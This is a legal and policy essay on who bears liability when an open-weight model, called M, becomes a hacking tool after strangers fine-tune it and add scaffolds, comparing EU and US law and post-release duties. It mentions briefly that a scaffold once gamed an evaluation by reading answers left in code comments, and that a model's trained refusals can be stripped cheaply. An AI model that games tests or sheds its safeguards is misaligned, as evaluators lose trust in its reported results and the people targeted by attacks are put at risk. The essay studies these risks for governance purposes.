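Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score is weak evidence about other software, because they tested one small artificial program and revised the scaffold through five versions against the same nine flaws. An early version even got a perfect score by reading the answers in the code's comments. They rely instead on the gap between the nine flaws found with the scaffold and the zero found without it, because tuning the scaffold doesn't help the model once the scaffold is removed. That is true, but tuning did raise the score with the scaffold, and a scaffold that hadn't been tuned on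 this program might have found only four flaws.

The comparison also omits a test that matters for liability, running the scaffold without the model. If the scaffold alone finds all nine flaws, the model added nothing. If it finds none, both parts were necessary, and any division of the nine between them is a matter of convention. The headline result of nine and zero fits both cases. The breakdown by flaw suggests that the model added little, since conventional tools accounted for seven of the nine, and a component that did not use the model had already found the one flaw credited to the model.

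A capable model can matter much more. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better scaffolds. It used a far larger open-weight model and 192 GPUs for a week, and found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser. Handwritten rules alone probably would not have found them.

A court could order the missing runs for M, since the weights and the scaffold are files that experts can copy. The scores below are invented for this comparison, except the 12 and 55 percent from the original case.

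| Run | Score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| The 2030 scaffold with no language model | 4 |
| Original M in the developer's set-up | 12 |
| Fine-tuned M in the developer's set-up | 20 |
| Original M in the 2030 scaffold | 43 |
| Fine-tuned M in the 2030 scaffold | 55 |

In these results, the scaffold produced most of the increase but was almost useless without M, so the developer could not fairly describe M as incidental. That description would have been fair if the scaffold had scored 50 percent with no model.

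### Substantial modification under the EU directive

Article 8(2) of the European Union's product liability directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, as a manufacturer. Product safety rules may set the threshold for a substantial modification. If they don't, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

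M's rise from 12 to 55 percent clearly increases the risk, but the condition about foresight can penalize a developer for predicting it. Suppose the developer wrote in January 2027 that people would probably build scaffolds good enough to take M over the concern line. Because the developer foresaw the change, the modification is arguably not substantial and the modifier is not a manufacturer. A developer that never considered the possibility would have a second defendant to share the cost. The condition makes sense for a machine whose maker has planned for a particular upgrade, but it gives developers of open weights a reason not to examine closely how their models might improve. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a change as foreseen only if the developer had predicted one of roughly the same size in its assessment.

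The words "outside the manufacturer's control" are a bigger worry for developers. The directive defines control to include authorising or consenting to someone else's modification, and an open licence permits anyone to modify the model. If that permission counts as consent, a stranger's modification would be within the developer's control. The developer would then lose the defence that the defect arose after release, because Article 11(2) removes it for substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control.

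The developer's best reply comes from the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which say that a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But that passage concerns components, not modifications, and an open licence does more than fail to prohibit changes. The recitals' example of consent is a maker of smart-home devices that agrees to another company's updates, which suggests a specific arrangement between known parties. A court would probably read consent that narrowly, because a wider reading would make a developer answerable for every change anyone makes, but the text does not rule out the wider reading.

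The original developer remains a manufacturer even if the modifier becomes one too. Two companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole sum from either. In its defence, the developer can try to show that the defect did not exist at release. A scaffold builder can try to show that the defect lies in the weights, a part of the product it did not modify. Someone who fine-tuned M would find that harder, because fine-tuning can change nearly all the weights.

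If a company sells a product that contains M, the directive may treat M as a component. M's developer is then liable if M was defective and made the whole product defective, unless the developer proves that the product's design caused the defect.

### The AI Act and the one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act sets regulatory duties but does not determine who compensates a victim. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, and takes on a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and border control. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), these duties will apply to most such uses from December 2027, so they would be in force when the stranger modifies M.

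The rules on high-risk systems would not help much, because breaking into networks is not on the list of high-risk purposes, and the rule on substantial modification covers systems that are already high-risk, whereas M is a general-purpose model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, see a serious gap, because if only original developers had duties, someone could fine-tune a powerful general model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. They think some modifiers must therefore become providers of the modified model, but they accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this.

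Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, a third of a fixed threshold applies instead.

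The threshold is far above the compute that ordinary fine-tuning uses. Suppose M took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train (an invented figure), which puts the threshold, a third of that, at 10²⁴. The 96 GPU-hours that took a Qwen coding model to 38 percent on SWE-bench Verified would come to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations if each GPU performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about one seven-thousandth of the threshold.

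The European Commission expects a modification this large to change a model significantly, and thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how it will change the systemic risk. Both points are plausible, but neither shows that smaller modifications leave a model much the same, and results from small fine-tuning runs suggest they can change it a lot. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

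The way the Commission counts compute widens the gap. For models without systemic risk, it counts only computation that directly updates the weights. If a modifier had the best model of 2030 write every training example for M, the compute used to write them would not count towards the one-third threshold. Adding a scaffold does not update the weights, so it can never meet the criterion, however dangerous it makes the model.

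The European Commission could in principle depart from the one-third threshold, because the underlying standard is a significant change in the model. That seems unlikely, because its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

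The obvious alternative is to measure behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, compares a model's abilities or individual answers before and after a change. It also considers proxies such as compute and data. A test of behaviour would detect M's rise, even if it cost almost nothing, if the testers used the stranger's scaffold. If they tested the bare weights, they would miss most of the rise.

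Hacker and Holweg want to combine a compute threshold with an assessment of new or increased risks, and to use the same test for the AI Act and the product liability directive. Anyone who became a new provider would also become a new manufacturer. This would be simpler than the current rules, but the risk assessment would have to identify most of the new manufacturers. If courts used the one-third criterion alone, hardly any modifier would be liable as a manufacturer. The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so courts are not obliged to use that criterion in product liability cases.

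### California's abandoned rule for derivatives

SB 1047, the vetoed Californian safety bill, dealt with scaffolds more directly than the European rules do. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would also have had to take reasonable care over "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy with more operations than that, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model.

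California's threshold was 30 percent of the minimum for a covered model, close to the Commission's third. Below that threshold, the original developer would have kept a duty of care over the modified model, whereas the Commission's criterion determines only whether the modifier acquires duties.

SB 1047 also had an exception for situations like the one in the experiment by Riegler and colleagues. A developer was not responsible for harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm. If M's scaffold had scored 50 percent by itself, and M was large enough for the bill to cover, M's developer would have had a good case for that exception.

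### Authorised changes and the AI LEAD Act

Under the AI LEAD Act, the product liability bill before the U.S. Congress, a developer would not be strictly liable for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, would be liable as a developer if they made such a modification. The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use and that the developer had "not authorized or reasonably anticipated".

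An open licence authorises changes in advance. Even without one, a developer that publishes weights can reasonably anticipate fine-tuning and scaffolds. On a literal reading, then, almost nothing done to an open-weight model would be a substantial modification, and the original developer would almost never benefit from the exception. A developer whose licence forbids modifications for hacking could argue that it never authorised such a change, but it would still have to show that it could not have anticipated the change, and the restriction is evidence that it did.

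The word "solely" is another obstacle. Harm from a scaffolded model nearly always depends partly on the weights.

The person who modifies a model might still be liable. The bill's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include many scaffolds, so a person who codes one may already be the developer of a separate product. A deployer who causes harm by intentionally misusing a system contrary to its intended use would also be liable as a developer. This provision covers an attacker more clearly than it covers someone who builds and shares a scaffold.

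### What courts have done with altered machines

American courts have dealt with modified products for decades, mostly in cases about factory and kitchen machinery. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* imposes strict liability only if the product reaches the user without substantial change, as the seller expected.

The case most favourable to M's developer is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, which New York's highest court decided in 1980. Reed-Prentice made a plastic-moulding machine that would not run while its safety gate was open. The factory that bought it cut a hole in the gate so that it could mould beads onto a continuous cord. A 17-year-old worker's hand went through the hole and the machine crushed it. There was evidence that Reed-Prentice knew, or should have known, that its gate did not suit this work.

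The court still ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a manufacturer need not design a product with safety features that nobody can bypass, and is not responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Courts in many other states, however, hold manufacturers liable for changes they could have foreseen.

New York itself narrowed the rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift's overhead guard was easy to remove, and the court let a claim continue because there was evidence that the maker had purposely built the forklift for use without it. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), another 17-year-old lost a hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard, even if *Robinson* bars a claim about the design. A jury put 5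 percent of the responsibility on Hobart and 95 percent on the shop, before allowing for the worker's own share.

The refusals that a developer trains into a model are a reasonable equivalent of the safety gate. If the stranger's fine-tuning mainly removed refusals, M's developer would cite *Robinson*. The victim would cite *Lopez* and argue that the developer had published a model whose refusals anyone could remove in an afternoon. The developer could reply that it had made them as hard to remove as anyone knew how.

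A scaffold fits these cases less well because it may make the model better at its work without disabling any safety feature. Adding one seems more like attaching a stronger motor to a machine than cutting a hole in its safety gate. The maker's liability then depends more on whether it should have expected someone to add the motor.

### When the last act is a crime

The worker in *Robinson* was doing his job, whereas Harm A is an attack. US courts often treat a deliberate crime as an intervening cause that frees people who were merely careless earlier from liability.

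After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, its owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued fertilizer manufacturers, arguing that they could have made their products harder to turn into explosives. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999. The bombers had altered the fertilizer by mixing it with other chemicals and used it to commit a crime, so the case is probably the best precedent M's developer has.

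Under section 449 of the *Restatement*, however, a crime does not break the chain of causation if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a building unlocked in an area with many burglaries cannot avoid liability by pointing out that the burglar chose to break the law.

Whether M is more like the fertilizer or the unlocked building depends on what the developer knew. Fertilizer companies sell to farmers, and very few buyers make bombs. M's developer had tested M's ability to break into networks, so it would be hard for it to argue that nobody could have expected a break-in. This puts a careful developer in a worse position than one that ran no test, but hacking is such a well-known misuse that the developer that ran no test could hardly claim ignorance either.

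European victims face less risk here, because under the directive a third party's crime does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes them.

### The case for moving responsibility to the modifier

Control is the best reason to hold the modifier responsible. The stranger chose what to build and could have measured the finished system, while M's developer may not have known in 2030 that the scaffold existed. Riegler and colleagues argue on this basis that the party with the most control over a system, and the best chance of predicting its behaviour, should have to assess its capability. In their experiment, that party is the person who builds the scaffold.

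They do not think current European law clearly applies to the scaffold builder, who is not the model's provider and may never put anything on the market. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, since it requires a manufacturer that uses open-source components in a product to check them and take responsibility for the security of the whole product. But the Act concerns how well a product resists attacks, and in this case M is carrying out the attack.

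Their proposal is also narrower than a rule about compensation, because it leaves regulators to decide who pays. They expect criminals to ignore it, but it would bind people who publish or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators and companies that build products on models.

Incentives support the same conclusion. If the original developer paid for all harm, a company building on M would have little reason to test its own product. A developer that had to pay for harm from every later change might also reasonably feel that it was insuring people it didn't know.

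The reply is that modification is the purpose of an open release. Developers publish weights so that other people will fine-tune them and build on them, and they often gain popularity as a result. A developer that invites anyone to improve its model and takes credit for the good changes cannot easily call the bad ones unforeseeable. Reed-Prentice, by contrast, wanted buyers to keep the gate on the machine it sold them.

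Hacker and Holweg add an economic argument for placing regulatory duties on original developers. Safeguards usually cost least at the source, where one organisation can act once instead of a thousand acting separately. But Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold the developer liable for risks that arise solely from how someone else applies the model, unless, for example, the developer failed to warn about known limitations.

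They also suggest keeping an unmodified copy of the model, so that investigators can rerun it and check whether the fault predates the modification. If the original behaves well under standard test conditions, they think it reasonable to blame the later changes. For published weights, this test would excuse developers too easily. M would score 12 percent and pass whether the stranger had added new skill or brought out skill that the developer had failed to look for. Investigators would need to test the original with every method the developer could have used in January 2027.

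The reply from purpose has a limit, because a developer who knows that people will modify M does not thereby accept responsibility for every result, however much work they put in. If a government laboratory spent as much on retraining M as the developer had spent on training it, the resulting model would in any useful sense be the laboratory's. A sensible rule would leave more of the responsibility with the developer when the modifier used ordinary, cheap methods, and shift it to the modifier as the modifier's contribution grew. Compute is a poor measure of that contribution because a scaffold can contribute a great deal without any. Runs like those in the table of M's scores would measure it better.

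### Modifiers without names or money

Moving responsibility to the modifier helps a victim only if the victim can find the modifier and the modifier can pay. People upload modified models and scaffolds under pseudonyms, often from other countries.

In an invented example, harm A costs a victim $10 million. A court assigns 80 percent of the responsibility to the stranger and 20 percent to M's developer, but the stranger has only $50,000.

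| Rule | The stranger pays | The developer pays | The victim goes without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each pays only its own share | $50,000 | $2 million | $7.95 million |
| Joint and several liability | $50,000 | $9.95 million | Nothing |

The EU directive applies joint and several liability if both parties are liable under it. US states differ, and many have restricted joint and several liability. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, uses the phrase "jointly and severally", but only for the portion of the harm that each party's conduct caused, which looks more like the first row. Under the bill, the deployer can be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The bill has no matching rule for a deployer who has disappeared, although with open weights the victim will often be unable to find the deployer.

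Each row is unfair to someone. In the first, the victim bears most of the loss despite doing nothing wrong. In the second, the developer pays nearly five times its share because the person who owed the rest was poor. The argument for the second is that the developer chose to release M to people it could not identify, while the victim had no say. This argument seems right if the developer was at fault in January 2027, but much weaker if it was not.

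### The stranger who modified M

The stranger escapes most of these rules. The table assumes that M came with an open licence and that the stranger shared the result online for free.

| Rule | What it measures | Does the stranger's change count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU directive, Article 8(2) | An unforeseen change that increases the risk, followed by commercial supply | No, because there was no commercial supply |
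| AI Act, Article 25 | A change to a high-risk system, or a new high-risk purpose | No |
| Commission guideline | Compute used, as a share of the original | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compute and money spent on fine-tuning | No |
| AI LEAD Act (a bill) | Whether the developer authorised or anticipated the change | Probably not |
| New York's rule on altered products | Whether the change destroyed a safety feature | Only if the fine-tuning removed refusals that would have prevented the harm |

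If a rule doesn't cover the stranger, responsibility does not automatically return to the developer. The victim still has to prove that M was defective or that the developer was careless, and if neither is true, there may be nobody with money who owes the victim anything. Ordinary negligence law still applies to the stranger, who may have been careless to share a hacking tool without testing it. But the stranger may not be the attacker. If they built the scaffold for honest security work and posted it for colleagues, they have much the same defence as the developer, that a criminal misused something useful.

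The developer's responsibility also depends on how thoroughly it tested M. If the testing was superficial, the stranger only did what the developer should have tried, and it would be strange if that relieved the developer of responsibility. If the testing was thorough, most of the responsibility belongs to the stranger and the attacker, even if neither can pay.

The answer changes if a company, rather than a stranger, modifies the model. Suppose a security firm builds the 2030 scaffold, fine-tunes M, and starts selling the result in the EU on 1 June 2030. The firm is easy to find and probably insured. If its changes are substantial and made outside the developer's control, it is a manufacturer under the directive, and a new ten-year period starts when it puts the modified product on the market, much as a replacement part on a small aircraft gets its own period. If the product was defective,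 someone hurt by it in March 2038 could sue the firm until 1 June 2040.

The developer's own ten years would normally have ended in January 2037. But if a court treated the open licence as consent, the modified product would arguably be the developer's too, and the victim could try to rely on the new period against both companies. The developer, which published M in 2027, might then face claims in 2040 over a product it had never seen.

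## What a developer can still owe once the weights are out

By 2030, M's developer cannot withdraw the copies other people hold and does not know who most of those people are. It still has the original weights, its training records and test results, and staff who understand the model. Does the developer still have duties, or did they end when it lost control of the weights?

### Responsibility and control

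Buytaert (2026), founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. A model's developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A hosting site controls what it displays about a file's origin and which checks it runs. A company that builds a product on the model controls which data and tools the product can reach. Users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

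The argument is that the party with control is the one that could still have changed the outcome. Punishing a party that could not have acted differently prevents nothing and seems unfair. Buytaert's example is Drupal, which anyone may copy. If a site owner uses it to run a fraudulent website, the owner is responsible, not the project. But if someone privately reports a security hole, the project's security team prepares a fix, keeps the hole secret until the fix is ready, and then tells every site owner to upgrade.

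On this view, M's developer is responsible for what it did in January 2027 and for anything it can still do in 2030, but not for the stranger's scaffold.

The obvious objection to tying a developer's duties to its control is that the developer chose to give up that control when it released the weights in 2027. Suppose two companies learn in 2030 that their models have crossed the concern line. One runs its model on its own machines and can shut it down that afternoon, so it would be careless not to. The other can't shut its model down because it published the weights. If duties simply shrink with control, the second company owes less for the same danger, even though it also enjoyed whatever popularity the open release brought.

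This objection is right that the developer should not benefit from its own helplessness, but it gives the developer nothing useful to do in 2030, since no penalty will make a recall possible. The objection is stronger when applied to the release decision. A developer that publishes weights gives up the ability to respond later, and a careful one has to weigh that loss beforehand. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, takes this approach. It recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because a hosted model's provider can restrict access and monitor use.

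A developer that met this stricter standard has already accounted for losing control of the weights. If a developer carelessly ignored the standard in 2027, its inability to act in 2030 is a poor excuse, because it results from that carelessness. Buytaert partly agrees, accepting that with a model that greatly helped people cause a catastrophe, nobody might have any real control after the developer published it.

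A broader principle is more useful for the years after release. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an organisation take on a safety task if it has enough information or capability to help, if it has much more of either than others in the supply chain, or if it could develop that capability. In 2030 M's developer has little control over M and cannot switch it off, but it probably knows more about M than anyone else does, so under this principle it should keep testing M.

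### Duties to act and duties to succeed

Once the weights are out, a developer can still perform many duties to act, such as re-testing M every year, but hardly any duties to succeed, such as making sure nobody uses M to break into a network. French lawyers have long made a similar distinction between obligations of means and obligations of result. A rule that confuses the two kinds of duty will either require the developer to do the impossible or excuse it from every duty.

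A duty to act can become a formality if a developer can claim to have met it merely by posting a warning where nobody will read it. The duty therefore has to include reasonable care in choosing a measure and carrying it out.

The table lists the main measures available after release.

| Measure | Can the developer do it alone? | Effect on honest users | Effect on someone intent on harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
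| Re-testing the original weights | Yes | None directly | None directly |
| Warning users | Only if it can reach them | They can add checks or stop using the model | None, or it draws attention to the danger |
| Warning defenders | Mostly | They can fix weaknesses in their own systems | Fewer easy targets |
| Publishing a safer version | Yes | Helps those who switch | None |
| Asking hosting sites to remove copies | No | They lose a convenient source | Slows people who cannot modify the model themselves |
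| Tracing derivatives | Partly | They can learn which products contain the model | They can hide the model's origin with some effort |
| Funding defences | Yes | Protects them whether or not they use the model | Attacks become harder |

Re-testing is the most dependable measure, because the developer still has the file and can try every new scaffold on it. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever there is a material change in, among other things, tool use or agent capabilities, instead of relying on the old assessment. They also suggest indirect sources of information. A developer that sells access to a hosted model can see how people try to misuse it, which may indicate what others are doing with downloaded copies. Re-testing doesn't prevent harm by itself, but the developer needs it to know what to warn people about.

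### Why a patch works for software and not for weights

Releasing a safer version seems the natural remedy, since software companies routinely fix faults this way. It works for them because installed programs usually check the company's servers for updates, and many devices install them automatically. Users also want the fix, since a security hole in a phone mainly endangers its owner.

Published weights have neither advantage. The file sits on someone's disk and doesn't connect to the developer, so the developer has no way to deliver a correction. And M's dangerous capability is a skill that an attacker values and will keep.

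Honest users can be slow to switch too. Tse and colleagues point out that when many products share a few open base models, an uncorrected flaw spreads to all of them, and a fix helps only the products whose makers adopt it. A safer M is still worth publishing for honest users. If M tends to leak private data, for example, a company using it for customer service has good reason to want a version that doesn't.

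Developers can help defend against deliberate attacks by funding work to patch the targets. If M is good at exploiting a particular weakness in hospital software, the software's maker can fix that weakness, and every hospital that installs the fix is safer from M and from any other tool that uses the same weakness. Tse and colleagues add that open weights can also help, because defenders can run the model on their own systems, but the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers.

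### Removing copies and tracing descendants

Hosting sites are probably the most useful place to intervene after release, though some models get past them. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Someone can also upload a modified copy under a new name, and Tse and colleagues report that such copies do not reliably keep the original's restrictions on use.

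Taking down dangerous modified versions of a model can still help. Few people can strip a model's safeguards and fine-tune it for hacking, but once a skilled team uploads such a version, anyone able to run a model can use it. Removing the upload won't stop the team, but it may stop some of the much larger group that depends on the team's work.

To ask for a removal, the developer has to recognise M's descendants. One method is a watermark, a hidden signal in the weights or in what the model writes. According to Casper and colleagues, ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models or compressing the file can make current watermarks on a model's output undetectable. Another method compares two sets of weights statistically to see whether they were trained independently. One such comparison takes little compute, but mapping a whole site would take millions of them, because every model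 has to be compared with every other.

M's developer has an easier job because it only has to compare M with each new upload. For 10,000 uploads, that means 10,000 comparisons, whereas comparing all the uploads with one another would take about 50 million. Existing methods work badly for models merged from several parents and for models that learned from M's answers without copying its weights.

Few developers seem to have prepared for this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of tools for tracing a model's origin, though some developers may use such tools without reporting it. A watermark in the weights has to be added before publication, so a developer that releases a model without one in 2027 can't use a watermark to trace those weights in 2030.

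### The American duty to warn after a sale

The US already has a legal model for duties of this kind. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the 1998 summary of product liability law, makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. As the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire set out in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), this requires four conditions:

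1. The product creates a substantial risk of harm, and the seller knows this or ought to.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Two lawsuits over Wil-Rich cultivators, a type of farm machine, show how courts use such conditions. The cultivator had two large wings that folded upright for transport, held up by hydraulic pressure and a metal pin. If the hydraulics were not working and someone pulled the pin, a wing fell.

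In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.* (1993), the Supreme Court of Kansas held that a manufacturer may have to warn past buyers about a life-threatening defect it discovers after the sale, if it can readily identify or trace them. The case concerned a field cultivator that Ryan Patton's father had bought in 1977. In April 1990, Patton replaced a hydraulic cylinder, stood under the wing and removed the pin, and the wing fell on him. The manufacturer had known of similar accidents since about 1983, the year a competitor, Deere, started fitting a safety latch to its own machines. Tracing the buyer was plausible because the local dealer kept a list of customers and had repaired this machine's cylinders in 1987. The court refused to impose any duty to recall or refit the machines.

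In a harder case, Leo Lovick was using another farmer's cultivator in May 1993 when a wing fell on him. Wil-Rich had made about 35,000 of the machines, and this one, sold in 1981, had changed hands at least once. The company did not start contacting owners until 1994, and argued that this was mainly because they were hard to find. A jury awarded about $2 million. In *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999), the Supreme Court of Iowa adopted section 10 and ordered a new trial because the jury had not been told to consider how hard it was to identify and reach the owners. That difficulty did not remove the duty to warn, and Lovick's lawyers could point out that Deere had tried to find its own customers.

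The Kansas duty covers only a defect that was in the product from the start, but section 10 can apply, according to its official commentary, "whether or not the product is defective at the time of original sale". If M's developer tested carefully in 2027 and M was not defective then, the Kansas rule would require no warning in 2030, while section 10 still might.

The Supreme Court of Kansas also ties the duty to hazards that arise when people use the product for its normal purpose, and breaking into hospitals is not M's normal purpose. The court added that a manufacturer need not tell past customers about advances in the state of the art. That rule concerns better safety devices, so a manufacturer need not announce that its newer machines are safer. The developer might argue that the 2030 scaffold is also an advance in the state of the art, but the scaffold makes M itself more dangerous.

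In *Jenks*, a man fell from the back of a golf car in 2006. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had written to the manufacturer, Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's lawyer asked for more details but apparently did not pass the information on inside the company. The federal court in New Hampshire let the claim about a continuing duty to warn go to trial. A court could likewise decide that a developer that stops reading reports about M in 2028 should have known what they contained.

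Not every state accepts a duty to warn after a sale. Illinois rejects it, according to Bexis (2024), who writes for lawyers defending drug and device makers.

### Why courts rarely require a recall

Section 11 of the same *Restatement* is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Bexis lists decisions from dozens of states that refuse to go further. Judges mainly argue that improving a product would become ruinously expensive if every safety improvement created a duty to recall older models, and that government agencies are better placed than juries to weigh the costs.

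California law is less clear-cut than that list suggests. Justia's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence*, a standard jury instruction with notes, describes a case in which a manufacturer told owners that its equipment was unsafe and offered to correct it for $500. The court thought a jury could still reasonably find the manufacturer negligent for not refitting the equipment.

The rule about voluntary recalls could discourage a developer from trying to recall weights. If M's developer asks Hugging Face to delete M but forgets two other sites that host it, a victim may argue that the developer undertook a recall and did it badly. The developer can answer that section 11 requires only reasonable care, which cannot include retrieving files from private disks. That answer is probably good enough, but a cautious legal department might still advise against attempting a recall.

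The European Union's product liability directive creates a similar worry. Article 7 requires courts to consider any recall or other safety intervention when they decide whether a product was defective, so withdrawing M in 2030 could become evidence against its developer. Kansas law does nearly the opposite, generally keeping a manufacturer's later improvements out of evidence so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The Kansas approach seems better for open weights, because so much depends on developers acting voluntarily.

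### Later defects under the EU directive

In Europe, a developer's liability can depend on whether it keeps control of a model after release. M's developer could normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after M reached the market. Article 11(2) of the European Union's directive removes this defence if the cause of the defect is within the manufacturer's control and is either software or a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". Control includes having "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades".

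On a broad reading of the directive, weights on a stranger's machine are still within the developer's control. According to heise's *Software providers beware*, a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can provide updates. M's developer can upload a new version at any time, so its control might last as long as the company does.

A narrower reading requires that the developer be able to supply an update to the copy in question, and the developer has no connection to the stranger's machine. The directive's recitals partly support this reading. They exclude liability where supplying or installing the update is beyond the manufacturer's control, such as when the owner doesn't install it. They also state that the directive itself creates no duty to provide updates.

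The most sensible interpretation is that the developer is responsible for offering a corrected M, but not for installing it on other people's machines, which it doesn't control. If the developer knows about a fault it could correct and publishes nothing, a person injured by a product whose maker would have installed the correction has a reasonable claim against the developer. The developer has a good defence if it published the correction and the product's maker ignored it.

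This does little to help the victim of harm A. The attacker would not have installed an update that weakened M, so its absence did not cause the harm. Article 11(2) matters for accidents among people who wanted a safe model, but hardly matters for deliberate misuse.

The broad reading could still hurt M's developer in another way, by weakening its development risk defence. This defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, and it depends on the state of knowledge when the product reached the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control. *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) describes the new directive as softening the old focus on the time of sale to account for this continuing control. If M stayed under its developer's control until 2030, the developer could no longer rely on the argument that a defect was undiscoverable in 2027. A careful developer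 would then answer for later growth in M's capabilities that it had no way to foresee. That seems too harsh when the developer cannot reach the copy, and is another reason to prefer the narrower reading.

The definition partly answers the objection about giving up control by choice. It refers to the ability to supply updates, so a developer that loses interest in M still has control if it could publish a corrected version.

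### Duties that last a fixed number of years

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets out the duty to provide security updates, while the directive can make a manufacturer pay if missing updates cause damage. Prighter's *Recital 31* reproduces the passage that connects the two laws.

The Act requires manufacturers to fix security holes throughout a support period. The period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Once issued, each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later. Buyers must be able to see the support period's end date when they buy.

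These duties start on 11 December 2027, about eleven months after M's release. If M counts as reaching the market when it was first uploaded, they would not apply to it unless someone substantially modified it after that date. The one exception is the duty to report security holes that attackers are already exploiting, which also covers older products. It is also unclear whether the Act's definition of software includes weights. Even if it does, M's skill at attacking other systems is not a security hole, because a security hole is a weakness in the product itself.

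The support period is still a useful pattern for weights. A similar rule could require developers to re-test a model, read incident reports and issue warnings for at least five years. For M, this rule would cover harm A but not harm B. A developer could carry out all three duties without controlling any downloaded copies.

The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, typically foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must report exploited security holes only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It has no required support period, and authorities cannot fine it.

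A company that publishes M as part of its business could not use these rules to avoid a manufacturer's duties. But a foundation that took over M's maintenance in 2029 might qualify under them, if M counted as open-source software at all. Such a handover would suit old models whose developers have stopped maintaining them, as long as it did not release the original developer from the duties it already had.

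The EU's AI Act also sets a fixed term for keeping records. Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. For general-purpose models, a foreign developer's EU representative must keep a copy of the documentation for the same period. However, the Act exempts many models with open licences unless they pose systemic risk, which it presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. At the invented figure of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, M would fall below that threshold, so its developer might not have to keep these records.

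This exemption looks like a mistake for open weights, because a negligence claim depends heavily on the developer's test logs. The product liability directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and courts presume a defect if it refuses. A developer that deleted its logs in 2028 has nothing to disclose and arguably has not refused. Keeping records costs very little and requires no control over anyone's copy, so ten years seems, if anything, too short. For M, that period would end before harm B.

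### Warning people about M in 2030

Suppose the stranger posts the scaffold and the fine-tuned weights online in May 2030. M's developer finds them, repeats the test in June and gets 55 percent. The developer now knows about the risk, which meets the first condition of section 10. If the stranger had kept the work private, the developer probably wouldn't have known of a risk to warn about.

The people who downloaded M are the hardest to reach. Unless the hosting site required them to register, the developer has no list like the Wil-Rich dealer's. The developer can post a notice on the download page. Honest companies using M may see it and restrict their products further, but the person planning harm A will learn from it only that M is more useful than it seemed.

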